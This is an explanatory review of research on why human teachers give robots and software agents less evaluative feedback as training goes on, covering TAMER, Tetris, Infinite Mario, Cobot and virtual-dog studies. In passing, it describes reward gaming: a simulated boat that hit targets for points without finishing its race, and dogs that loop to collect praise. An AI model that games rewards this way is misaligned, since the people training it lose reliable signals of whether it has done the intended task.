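# Why people give robots less feedback as training sessions go on, and what keeps them teaching

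## What does teaching by feedback involve, and how is a teacher's engagement measured?

In teaching by evaluative feedback, a person (the teacher) watches a robot or software agent (the learner) act and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done, usually by pressing one of two keys. The learner adjusts its behaviour towards whatever the teacher approves of. The teacher has to recognise good behaviour, but does not have to write code or perform the task. Researchers call this method interactive reinforcement learning or interactive shaping. The second name comes from an animal-training technique developed by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour.

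Teaching by feedback works only while people keep pressing the keys, and they tend to press them often early in a session and rarely later. Many experiments on this decline use TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a learning method that Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

### A session from the teacher's side

Knox and Stone tried their method on Tetris, a puzzle game in which pieces made of four blocks fall onto a board. When blocks fill a row, it disappears and the rows above drop down. The game ends when the stack grows past the top. In the research version, the learner chooses only the final position of each piece, and its score is the number of rows it clears.

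The *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) includes the instructions given to teachers. After watching a piece land, the teacher could press "p" to approve of the placement, press "n" to disapprove, or press nothing while the next piece fell. Pressing a key several times gave stronger feedback. Practice took about ten minutes and the real session about fifteen. The instructions also advised teachers to punish anything connected with a bad habit and, if a wanted move never appeared, to punish more often until it did, then reward it heavily.

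The version for AI students and postdocs, who were some of the earliest teachers, included a line allowing them to speed up the game and stop giving feedback if they got bored because the learner was too good and never lost. This permission matters when interpreting how often they pressed the keys.

Other studies use the same arrangement with different equipment. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used a wheeled robot called Nexi. Knox, the only teacher, held a presentation remote with one button for approval, one for disapproval and a third that switched learning on and off. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Each visitor trained for up to 15 minutes and could quit at any moment, and the space bar switched between training the learner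 and watching it. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), teachers set the reward with a slider rather than pressing keys.

The museum visitors taught a character to play Infinite Mario, an adaptation of the video game Super Mario Bros in which Mario runs to the right past monsters, pits and walls. At each moment the learner picks one of 12 combinations of direction, jumping and sprinting. Finishing a level earns 100 points, collecting a coin or killing a monster earns 1, dying subtracts 10, and every time step subtracts 0.01.

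### How TAMER turns key presses into behaviour

In either game, a state is the situation the learner faces, such as the current Tetris board and the piece about to fall. An action is something the learner can do in that state, such as placing the piece in one of the possible positions. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training means changing that rule. A time step consists of one action and the teacher's chance to judge it.

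In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a formula that returns a number after each action, and the learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Writing a good formula is hard. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a simulated boat that was supposed to finish a race but learned to hit targets along the track, because these earned more points. Teaching by feedback requires no such formula, because the reward function is, as Li and colleagues put it, "in the human teacher's mind".

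TAMER estimates that hidden function, H(s,a), which is the feedback the teacher would give for action a in state s. The learner builds an approximation, Ĥ(s,a) (pronounced "H-hat"), and repeats the same loop at every time step.

1. It computes Ĥ(s,a) for each action open to it. In Tetris, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, measurements of how a placement changes the board: the column heights, the number of holes and so on.
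2. It takes the action with the highest prediction. This is the greedy action.
3. It adds up the teacher's key presses for that action, +1 for each approval and −1 for each disapproval. The total, h, is the label.
4. It computes the error, h − Ĥ(s,a), and shifts each weight by the error times the feature's value times a small step size.

One key press can change the learner's predictions for many boards. Suppose all weights start at zero and the step size is 0.01. The learner drops a piece that creates two holes, and the teacher presses "n" once. The prediction was 0 and the label is −1, so the error is −1, and the weight on holes changes by 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02. Holes then contribute −0.04 to the prediction for any placement that creates two of them, even on boards the teacher has never judged. This is why a few minutes of feedback can be enough. In Knox and Stone's experiment, the Tetris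 learners averaged about 66 rows per game by their third game, while the reinforcement learning programs used for comparison had learned little or nothing by then.

TAMER chooses each action by predicting only the next bit of feedback. A placement can look fine now and cause trouble ten pieces later, but Knox and Stone argue that a good teacher foresees the trouble and punishes the placement at once, so the feedback already reflects long-term consequences. They also found that the learner did not need to try random actions to discover better ones. If the teacher keeps punishing a bad choice, the feedback TAMER predicts for it falls below the prediction for some alternative, and the learner switches. This works only if the teacher knows that a better action exists and is still giving feedback.

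Timing also complicates teaching by feedback. A Tetris piece takes more than a second to fall, so the learner can credit each key press to the previous piece. In Mountain Car, the other task in the 2009 experiments, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a teacher reacts.

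TAMER therefore spreads each press over recent time steps, in proportion to the probability that the teacher meant each one. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds, and for Mountain Car they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Each time step gets credit equal to the share of that range it covers. If a press arrives just as a time step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. The original algorithm averages the features of those steps, weighted by credit, and makes one update. Later versions give each step its own label, the sum of all the credit it receives.

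In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network so that the learner could work from much richer input, such as the pixels of a screen. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both versions as "reward replacement", in which predicted human feedback takes the place of the task's own reward.

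### A supply of labels that can run out

A coded reward function returns a number after every time step for as long as the program runs. Infinite Mario's scoring, for example, deducts a hundredth of a point each time. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), however, point out in *How humans teach agents* that feedback from a person can vary in frequency and quality, and that the learner's behaviour can affect both.

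Knox and Stone designed TAMER to skip the learning update when the teacher presses no key. Counting silence as a label of zero would have treated it as a neutral rating, when the teacher might not be paying attention or might have quit because they were satisfied with the result. Later Tetris and Mario studies followed the same rule and suspended learning until the next key press.

A silent teacher does the learner no direct harm, but the learner stops improving and keeps playing with the policy it had at the last key press. Most of the nine people who trained Tetris learners in 2009 had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth of ten games. The best game of the experiment, 809 rows, came later, in game nine, and Knox and Stone attributed it to luck in the order of the pieces.

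More recent systems try to reduce this dependence. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), methods that learn from live feedback typically assume that the person stays involved throughout. GUIDE, the system it builds on, drops that assumption by training a second model on the feedback collected so far. That model supplies the training signal after the person leaves, but it can only extend judgements the teacher has already made, so it is still limited by what the teacher does while present. A system can also request feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares feedback that people volunteer with feedback that a robot system requests at a preset rate, and treats the extra effort for the person as something to weigh against the extra data.

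### Three measures of engagement

*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) defines engagement as the depth of a teacher's participation and measures it by how long the teacher trains, how much feedback they give, and how often they give it. Training time can be counted in minutes or in time steps, and these measures can differ when teachers set the speed of the game. The amount of feedback can be counted as key presses or as time steps with at least one press. Feedback frequency here means the share of time steps on which the teacher gives any feedback. Researchers usually track it in blocks of time steps, with 80 per block in the experiments by Knox and colleagues and 200 in the museum.

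The measures need not agree. Take three imaginary teachers:

| Teacher | Time steps trained | Steps with feedback | Key presses | Feedback frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 | 180 | 180 | 60% |
| Ben | 1,200 | 240 | 240 | 20% |
| Chloe | 300 | 90 | 360 | 30% |

Whether Ana, Ben or Chloe was the most engaged depends on which column is used to measure engagement. Ben trained four times as long as Ana and gave more feedback, but at a third of the rate. Chloe pressed the keys the most, four times per verdict, but judged the fewest placements.

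Real teachers diverge in the same way. Li and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris learners with an ordinary display, an added graph of the learner's scores, or an added graph of its uncertainty. Compared with the ordinary-display group, the score-graph group averaged 2.2 times the training time and 5.7 times the time steps, but only 1.7 times the key presses. The uncertainty-graph group averaged 1.3 times the training time, 2.7 times the time steps and 3.9 times the key presses. Per time step, the score-graph group therefore pressed keys about 30 percent as often as the ordinary-display group, and the uncertainty-graph group about 44 percent more often. A few very long sessions weigh heavily in these ratios of group averages, but it is clear enough that one group pressed less often per step and the other more often. The score-graph group's time steps also increased more than its training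 time, which suggests that these teachers ran the game faster.

Minutes can also mislead because learning may be switched off for part of a session. When Knox taught the Nexi robot to move as if an object were repelling it like a magnet, the session lasted 16.4 minutes, but learning was on for only 7.3 of them. None of the three measures shows whether the teaching worked. To test that, researchers save the learner's policy at intervals and have each saved version play, typically for 20 games, without a teacher or further learning. The average score is called offline performance.

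When reading a curve of feedback over time, the most important distinction is between teachers who slow down and teachers who leave. Suppose ten teachers each give feedback on half of all time steps, and five of them go home after step 1,000. If the researcher counts the absent five as zeros, average frequency drops from 50 to 25 percent, even though the remaining five give feedback as often as before. If the researcher averages only over those still training, it stays at 50 percent.

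Knox and colleagues removed people who trained for fewer than 720 time steps in one experiment and 800 in the other, so their curves can show feedback declining but hardly anyone quitting. They also removed nine people from the second experiment who had barely responded. The Tetris study by Li and colleagues is a better source on quitting, because people trained at home as often as they liked over seven days. All 16 teachers with the ordinary display had stopped by time step 2,800, while the most persistent person in the study continued to about 20,000. Even in this study, pausing and quitting are hard to tell apart, because a session turned off automatically when the teacher gave no feedback, and any key press, perhaps days later, turned it back on.

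## How quickly does feedback fall off during a session?

In the largest experiment on the subject, feedback dropped sharply within 15 minutes. Li and colleagues had visitors to the NEMO science museum train an agent to play Infinite Mario, and counted how many time steps in each block of 200 received feedback. In all four groups of visitors, the count rose at first and then "decreased dramatically".

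Other experiments produced different curves. In the Tetris study by Li and colleagues, where people trained at home, the last of the teachers with the ordinary display stopped after about 2,800 time steps. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that feedback became more frequent during most of a session. The results differ partly because of what the researchers counted, whom they left out of the averages and how they worded the instructions.

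### Fifteen minutes at the museum

The museum visitors trained in groups of up to four, usually relatives or friends. They sat at separate tables in the same room, facing away from each other. Li and colleagues filmed every face because they also wanted to know whether a learner could use facial expressions as feedback. They told some visitors that their expressions would help train the learner, although only key presses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard ranking them against the others in the room, which made no significant difference to how much feedback they gave.

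Of the 561 people recruited, Li and colleagues analyzed 498. Of these, 109 had neither the leaderboard nor the instruction about expressions, 100 had only the instruction, 135 had only the leaderboard, and 154 had both. The other 63 were excluded, mostly for misunderstanding the task, alternating approval and disapproval at random, or interrupting their relatives. Only one person was listed as excluded for leaving early, a visitor who quit after five minutes.

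These people gave a lot of feedback before and during the drop. Li and colleagues used 107,395 approving and 99,702 disapproving key presses from the sessions to study facial expressions, an average of about 416 presses for each of the 498 visitors. That is roughly one every two seconds of a full session.

Some visitors were probably still getting used to the keys and to Mario's behaviour during the first few hundred steps, which may explain the early rise. They had no practice period because the researchers worried that practice would make them tired of making faces. The students in the Tetris experiments by Knox and colleagues practised first, so their curves don't include this stage.

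The later fall is harder to interpret. Visitors could not give feedback while they had training switched off to watch the learner play. If the plot includes those time steps, some of the drop comes from people checking what they had taught. Li and colleagues do not say whether it does, and they report no statistical test of the decline. Every visitor also saw a graph of the learner's scores, so there was no comparison group with a plain screen.

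### A week of Tetris, and the problem of people leaving

For the Tetris study, Li and colleagues recruited 70 people from more than ten countries. They excluded 19 who never started or who trained several learners because they returned under the wrong ID, leaving 51. The 16 who saw the ordinary display are the baseline for how feedback declines when nothing is done to prevent it. The two groups who also saw a graph kept giving feedback for much longer.

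Li and colleagues plotted key presses per 200 time steps, whereas the museum study counted steps with feedback. Key presses can fall because teachers press fewer times for each placement they judge, even if they judge as many placements as before.

The bigger difficulty is that the baseline group shrank to nothing, so at least the last part of the fall in its curve came from people leaving. The earlier part could have come from people leaving too. Take ten imaginary teachers who each give feedback on 100 of every 200 time steps for as long as they train, and suppose that two of them leave after each block:

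| Time steps | Teachers still training | Steps with feedback, all teachers | Mean over the original ten | Mean over those still training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 8 | 800 | 80 | 100 |
| 401–600 | 6 | 600 | 60 | 100 |
| 601–800 | 4 | 400 | 40 | 100 |

Mean feedback across the original ten people falls by 60 percent in 800 steps because some of them left. Those who stayed did not slow down, even though the curve looks exactly like that of a group gradually losing interest.

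Averaging only over the people still training does not fully solve the problem, because those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose that in the first block, five teachers each give feedback on 150 steps and the other five on 50, for a mean of 100. The less active five then leave, and the rest slow down to 100 steps in the second block. The mean among those still training stays at 100, even though all ten teachers have slowed down or left.

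Telling these cases apart requires either the number of people still training in each block or a separate curve for each person. Li and colleagues give neither for feedback in the Tetris study. When they plotted how well the learners played, they accounted for people who left by carrying each learner's final score forward. The same method doesn't work for feedback, because someone who has left gives none.

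People in the study probably gave feedback less often as training went on, in addition to leaving. Li and colleagues mapped the Tetris boards that the learners had encountered, and boards without feedback far outnumbered those with it, so teachers must often have stayed silent during training. But the map covers all three groups and does not show whether individual teachers gave less feedback over time.

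The museum study has a milder version of the same problem. Its 15-minute limit prevented the very large differences in training time seen at home, but Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 498 left early or how many contributed to the last blocks of the plot.

The distinction makes little difference to a learner with one teacher, which gets no new labels in either case, but it matters a lot for anyone trying to fix the problem. A teacher who has slowed down is still watching and may respond to something the learner does, while nothing on the screen can bring back a teacher who has closed the program.

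### What happens when everyone stays?

Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding people who stopped early, so any decline in their curves must come from teachers giving feedback less often.

Their participants were undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin. In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching a Tetris learner, and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording of one. The researchers compared feedback frequency over nine blocks of 80 time steps and found no significant difference between the groups, and no sign that the frequency changed differently over time. They also calculated odds of more than four to one in favour of the two groups giving feedback equally often. In the second experiment, the baseline group was 19 students whose learner always took the greedy action.

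These data would be ideal for measuring how fast individuals slow down, but Knox and colleagues tested whether the groups differed and did not report a test of whether feedback fell from the first block to the last. They present the curves only as plots. They describe the frequency of feedback in the first experiment as "quite high", which suggests that the students gave plenty of feedback over the session as a whole.

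Li and colleagues later described the result more strongly. Their museum study cites the work by Knox and colleagues, along with their own earlier research, as showing that people give "copious feedback early in training but very sparsely thereafter". The written results of Knox and colleagues do not establish that feedback became very sparse. Their first experiment covered only 720 time steps, about a quarter of the time it took for the last of the 16 home teachers to stop, so a much steeper fall could have followed.

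Even with a fixed group, an average can hide big differences between people. By the ninth block of the second experiment, 23 of the 79 learners cleared at most one row per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. Only two fell between 5 and 20. When Knox and colleagues looked only at teachers whose learners had reached a reasonable standard, feedback was generally more frequent in every group. In the baseline group, this excluded only three of the 19 students. With samples this small, a few people who are struggling or have given up can noticeably lower the curve.

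### The instructions change the curve

The two experiments by Knox and colleagues also show how much a single phrase in the instructions can affect feedback. In the first, the instructions for each key began "If it has made a [good/bad] move, press". The students gave so much feedback that the researchers changed this in the second experiment to "If you feel it is necessary to [reward/punish] it, press". They wanted to lower the usual frequency and give people more freedom to set their own pace.

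The change in wording worked as intended, and the 19 baseline students in the second experiment gave feedback less often than the 27 teachers in the first, although both groups trained the same kind of learner and knew they were teaching. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the two wordings came from separate experiments and Knox and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference. But they predicted the direction of the change, and the groups did not differ in any other obvious way.

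The wording of the instructions could affect how quickly feedback falls off as well as how much people give. Someone told to press a key after each good or bad move should press about as often for a good learner as for a bad one. But someone told to press only when it seems necessary can reasonably stop once the learner is playing well, so their feedback will decline even if they are alert, interested and following the instructions.

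In Knox and Stone's 2009 experiment, most of the Tetris teachers had stopped giving feedback by the halfway point. But the instructions for AI students and postdocs had expressly allowed this, so it isn't clear evidence that teachers slow down.

Li and colleagues gave their home teachers more neutral instructions, asking them to train a learner "by giving positive and negative feedback" and explaining how. A difference between the home teachers' curve and the students' curves could therefore come from the wording, the setting, the length of training or the measure.

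### A robot that got more feedback over time

Based on earlier work, Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to decline as people got used to the activity. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants dragged the mouse up to send approval and down to send disapproval, and could also aim a message at a particular object. They trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task she could then do alone.

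The ratio of feedback messages to robot actions rose over the first three quarters of training. It averaged 0.77 over the entire session, and by the third quarter many people were sending about one message per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues divided each person's own session into quarters, so people who trained briefly count as much in each quarter as people who trained for a long time. The rise therefore could not have come from people leaving at different times.

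These results call for caution because the published graphs stop after the third quarter and would miss a decline in the fourth. Thomaz and colleagues do not report a statistical test of the trend, and a software error interrupted four of the 18 sessions. Fifteen people also approved of an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to tell Sophie to use it next, so not all the messages were judgements of what Sophie had just done.

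Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that feedback falls from the first minutes onwards. In interviews, participants said that at some point they had realised their feedback was helping, even when Sophie did not react immediately, and had then given more of it. Feedback aimed at objects did decline. Many people tried it early on and gave up when it seemed to have no special effect, and the learning program did in fact treat those messages like any others.

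Sophie also learned differently from a TAMER learner. It used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which early behaviour is fairly random and the benefits of feedback may not appear until the next attempt. Several participants said Sophie made large improvements all at once. A Tetris learner trained with TAMER can play reasonably well within a few minutes, so its teacher has fewer mistakes to correct.

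### Five months of rewards and punishments

Most of these sessions lasted minutes or hours, but in *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues recorded feedback for five months, from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Cobot was a chat program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talked in shared rooms. Every few minutes it did something unprompted, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people chimed in if they agreed with a phrase. Anyone could reward or punish it by typing a command. Playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" also counted as feedback, but with less weight.

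Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about one for every 20 actions. Feedback per action declined over the five months, whether the researchers subtracted punishments from rewards or added the two together.

Feedback declined more steeply than it appears to in the published curve. Isbell and colleagues plotted a running average that starts from the first action, and whenever a running average is falling, the current rate is lower than the average. For example, if users responded to 20 of the first 100 actions and none of the next 100, the running average after 200 actions would still be 10 percent, even though feedback had stopped.

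A few people supplied much of the feedback. Of the 254 users who gave any, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, whom the researchers called User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. The overall curve therefore combines many people who tried the commands briefly with a few committed teachers.

The individual curves are therefore more informative. User M and another committed teacher, User S, both gave feedback less often as time went on, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. It chose roll calls for User M with 99 percent probability and comments on the mood of the room for User S with 38 percent probability, compared with 11 percent for each action if it had picked evenly among its nine. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. They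 also thought that users' tastes changed, since LambdaMOO users valued novelty and could come to find a once-popular feature irritating.

Even these two curves do not fully distinguish giving feedback less often from spending less time with Cobot, because Isbell and colleagues do not report how long User M and User S were in the room with it. If either user logged in less often in September than in May, their feedback would have declined even if they behaved the same way while they were there.

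Cobot is now often cited for the general claim that people tend to give less feedback over time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite it for this claim in their survey, along with two other works. They discuss the decline under the heading of fatigue, but Isbell and colleagues attributed it to satisfaction and changing tastes and did not measure tiredness.

### Physical robots and children in a classroom

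There is much less evidence about people teaching physical robots. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers 20 robot studies published between 2020 and 2025, some of which used simulations. The most common measure of how people gave feedback was the total amount, which eight studies recorded. A total cannot show a decline, because it is the same whether someone gives 100 labels evenly over an hour or all in the first ten minutes. Only one of the 20 studies evaluated the timing of feedback, and ten had fewer than 25 participants. The earlier experiment with the Nexi robot also adds little evidence, since its only teacher was Knox, who had invented the learning method.

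In some newer systems the program decides when people give feedback, so feedback may decline for reasons unrelated to the teacher. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a method that learns from people's ratings of short stretches of behaviour and collects those ratings more often at the start of training than later. The ratings would become less frequent even if the teacher were willing to continue at the initial rate.

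*Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite arrangement. The study involved 58 children aged eight and nine at a British primary school, and the analysis used data from 53 of them. The children taught a small humanoid robot either French words for body parts or the grammatical categories of French words. The robot used TAMER. It picked an answer to a multiple-choice question, and the child pressed a button to mark it right or wrong.

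Each game had 15 rounds, and the robot waited for the child's feedback before moving on. It prompted the child after ten seconds of silence and suggested using the hint button fifteen seconds later. These rules left little room for feedback frequency to fall, and Tarakli and colleagues do not report a decline. The experiment shows that children can keep giving feedback for 15 rounds when the game requires it, but not how often they would give it if they were free to stay silent.

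The children did take less time as the session went on. In the vocabulary game, the median time per round fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 seconds in the last five. The median time they spent reading the help panel also fell, from 1.1 seconds per round to zero. In the grammar game, help-panel use did not fall significantly. Tarakli and colleagues interpret the faster rounds as a sign that the children were becoming more efficient teachers, which is plausible because they were learning the words themselves. But the children may also have been answering less carefully. Their verdicts were 89 percent accurate in the vocabulary game and 74 percent in the grammar game, but these are averages over all 15 rounds, so they don't show whether accuracy changed as the children sped up.

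## Do teachers stop because the learner seems to have learned?

Isbell and colleagues thought that Cobot's most enthusiastic teachers gave less feedback because they were satisfied with what it had learned. If so, a fall in feedback can be a sign of sensible teaching. Similarly, a parent may cheer the first time a child ties a shoelace but not a year later, even if they are still paying attention.

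The explanation works only if teachers notice that the learner has improved and judge its actions against its usual behavior. TAMER instead assumes that H(s,a), the feedback the learner tries to predict, depends only on the situation and the action, so a tidy Tetris placement should get the same feedback in the fifteenth minute as in the first.

### The same step, judged by the dog's past

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call feedback policy-dependent when it varies with how the learner already behaves. Earlier researchers had noticed that people give less feedback over time, but tiredness could also explain that. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for an effect that tiredness could not easily produce, in which teachers praise an action if the learner has behaved one way before and criticize the same action if it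 has behaved another way.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. Some people had a "bad" dog, which walked straight through the green. Others had an "alright" dog, which avoided the green but took a detour, or a "good" dog, which took the shortest route that avoided the green. The researchers told people which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of each kind.

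After every step, the teacher gave feedback on a slider that ran from punishments, such as scolding or a mild electric shock, to rewards, such as praise or treats. The researchers converted its position to a number from −50 to 50, with zero for "do nothing". They had programmed the dog's movements in advance, so the feedback didn't change them. Each dog took its usual route twice, then every dog took the alright route. Everyone therefore judged the same first step of the same detour, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

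| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and criticise it when it was not. Feedback for the bad dog differed significantly from feedback for the alright dog and for the good dog, but feedback for those two did not differ significantly. A TAMER learner would treat the praise and criticism as contradictory labels for the same action.

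Individuals disagreed a lot, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. Telling people that their dog is "bad" invites them to compare its next walk with its earlier ones, so the effect might be weaker when teachers have to work out the learner's record themselves. The experiment shows that a learner's past can turn praise into criticism, but everyone had to respond after every step, so it could not test whether that past can also make a teacher stop responding.

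### How praise fades as an action becomes a habit

MacGlashan and colleagues describe several teaching strategies that depend on the learner's current behaviour. In one, which they call diminishing returns, the teacher gradually reduces praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. This saves the teacher effort. It also removes the need for a separate test at the end, because the learner is already performing with little help by the time the praise stops.

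They model this kind of feedback with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from state s onward, which is the average of Q over its possible actions, weighted by how often it picks each one. The advantage therefore measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's normal behaviour.

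Take a learner with two possible actions, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and suppose it picks the good one with probability p. Then V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The good action has an advantage of 1 − p, and the bad one has an advantage of −p. If teachers give feedback equal to the advantage, it changes as follows while the learner improves:

| Probability of the good action (p) | Praise for a good action | Criticism for a bad action | Average size of feedback per time step |
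|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Praise for the good action falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the learner goes from choosing it half the time to choosing it 90% of the time. Criticism of each mistake gets harsher, but mistakes become so rare that the average amount of feedback still falls. Teachers cannot see p, the probability that the learner chooses the good action, so they would have to estimate it from the learner's actions.

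The table shows the size of feedback, while most of the experiments on declining engagement count how often people press a key. A gradual decline in size can produce a sudden drop in frequency. Suppose a teacher presses a key only when the feedback would be at least 0.2. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, this teacher responds to every action. Once p passes 0.8, praise falls below the threshold and the teacher responds only to mistakes, so the share of time steps with feedback drops from 100 percent to under 20 percent, even though the teacher is watching just as closely and following the same rule. A steadily improving learner could therefore produce a steep drop like the one at the museum, although nobody has shown that this happened there.

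The dog experiment only partly fits the formula. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 0.5 and the good route 1. The alright route then has an advantage of 0.5 if the dog always takes the bad route, and −0.5 if it always takes the good route. People's average feedback was positive in the first case and negative in the second, as the formula predicts. If the dog always takes the alright route, the advantage is zero, so people should have been indifferent, but their average feedback was −18.3, the lowest of the three groups.

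The instructions may explain this, because the goal they set was the fastest safe route and the alright dog was making no progress towards it. People seem to have compared the dog with the goal as well as with its own past. The experiment did not directly test diminishing returns, which concerns praise for correct behaviour, because the action people judged was always part of a detour.

One member of the research team deliberately used diminishing returns to teach a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, five behaviours such as following a ball. Each took less than two minutes to teach, including checking that it worked. But this teacher was an expert working with a learning algorithm designed to handle praise that fades, so the demonstration doesn't show what most people do without being asked.

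### Praise as a message

Whether it makes sense to stop praising or rewarding a learner depends on what the feedback is for. A dog that walks to the house only to get a biscuit will probably stop coming if its owner stops handing out biscuits. But if the owner uses praise to show the dog that it did the right thing, there is less reason to repeat the praise once the dog has understood.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) devised a way to tell whether people use rewards and punishments to communicate or to reinforce behavior. Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 individual steps, each by a different dog. The researchers then checked whether a dog could earn more reward by walking in circles than by entering the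 house.

Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that let the dog earn a positive total by walking in a loop. On a scale from −1 to 1 per step, one six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned an average total of 1.20, because praise for the correct steps outweighed punishment for the wrong ones. A dog that wanted as many treats as possible would keep repeating the loop, while one that treated praise as information about the right route would go into the house. The result held with 80 more people, whether the rewards and punishments were physical, such as biscuits and shocks, or verbal.

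If praise is a message, teachers can reasonably stop giving it once the learner seems to have learned, but Ho's participants were slow to stop. In a later experiment, 41 people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over four days and then perform perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps on the way to the house fell by about 0.047 per day. On the twelfth day, after a week of perfect behaviour, it still averaged 0.43.

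Individual results vary more than this average suggests. *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* (Ho, 2015), a thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that only 17 of the 41 people significantly reduced their feedback once the dog had mastered the task, and only three stopped rewarding it altogether. The 16 people with some experience of training dogs cut back much more consistently than the other 25. Comparing several personal traits, as Ho did, raises the risk of a chance finding, but this difference remained significant after Ho corrected for that risk. Dog owners did not cut back more than people without dogs.

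Diminishing returns may therefore be partly a skill that people learn from training animals. That would make it a weaker explanation for the sharp decline among museum visitors, who as far as anyone knows were mostly not expert trainers. But unlike the museum visitors, Ho's participants had to respond to every step before they could continue, so praise took no more effort than choosing "do nothing". With a keyboard, staying silent is easier than giving praise, so a mild loss of enthusiasm might be enough to make someone stop pressing keys.

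People can also reduce praise because the learner is exploiting it. In the thesis's final experiment, 175 people trained dogs that did learn from their feedback, and some of these dogs were programmed to collect as much reward as possible. Several teachers said they changed the size of their rewards after realising that the dog was trying to get more treats. Praise would fall in much the same way whether the teacher was satisfied or had noticed the dog exploiting the rewards.

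### Can teachers tell that the learner has improved?

Teachers can respond to progress only if they see it, and most people seem to see it fairly well. After each day of training, Ho's participants rated the dog's ability and how much it had improved since the previous day. In the experiment with seven perfect days, their ratings of ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with the dog's programmed ability, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for improvement was 0.49. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more of a learner's actions to judge a change in ability than to judge ability.

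When teachers stop giving feedback because the learner is good, they leave it in a reasonable state. But if they stop because it no longer seems to be improving, they may leave it stuck with a mediocre policy, and they may also have misjudged whether it was still improving.

More recent work suggests that people can follow the progress of robots as well as that of cartoon dogs. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by reinforcement. One cleaned a room while avoiding vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. Each person watched clips from the early, middle and late stages of training and estimated how much of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose steadily and closely followed the robots' learning curves.

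The clips made progress unusually easy to see because they covered the cleaning robot's 10,000 training attempts in 94 seconds. A Tetris teacher, by contrast, sees every placement at normal speed, and a run of awkward pieces can make a good learner look bad.

People who watched these videos also overestimated what a learner remembers. In an earlier round of nine interviews about a simpler game, one person said of the learner that "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto, because he memorized it". Someone who believes this has little reason to keep approving of correct moves. But a TAMER learner playing Tetris does not store rules this way, and later feedback on one board can worsen its predictions for boards it was already handling well. Hilpert and colleagues did not test whether people who credited the robots with better memories would give them less feedback.

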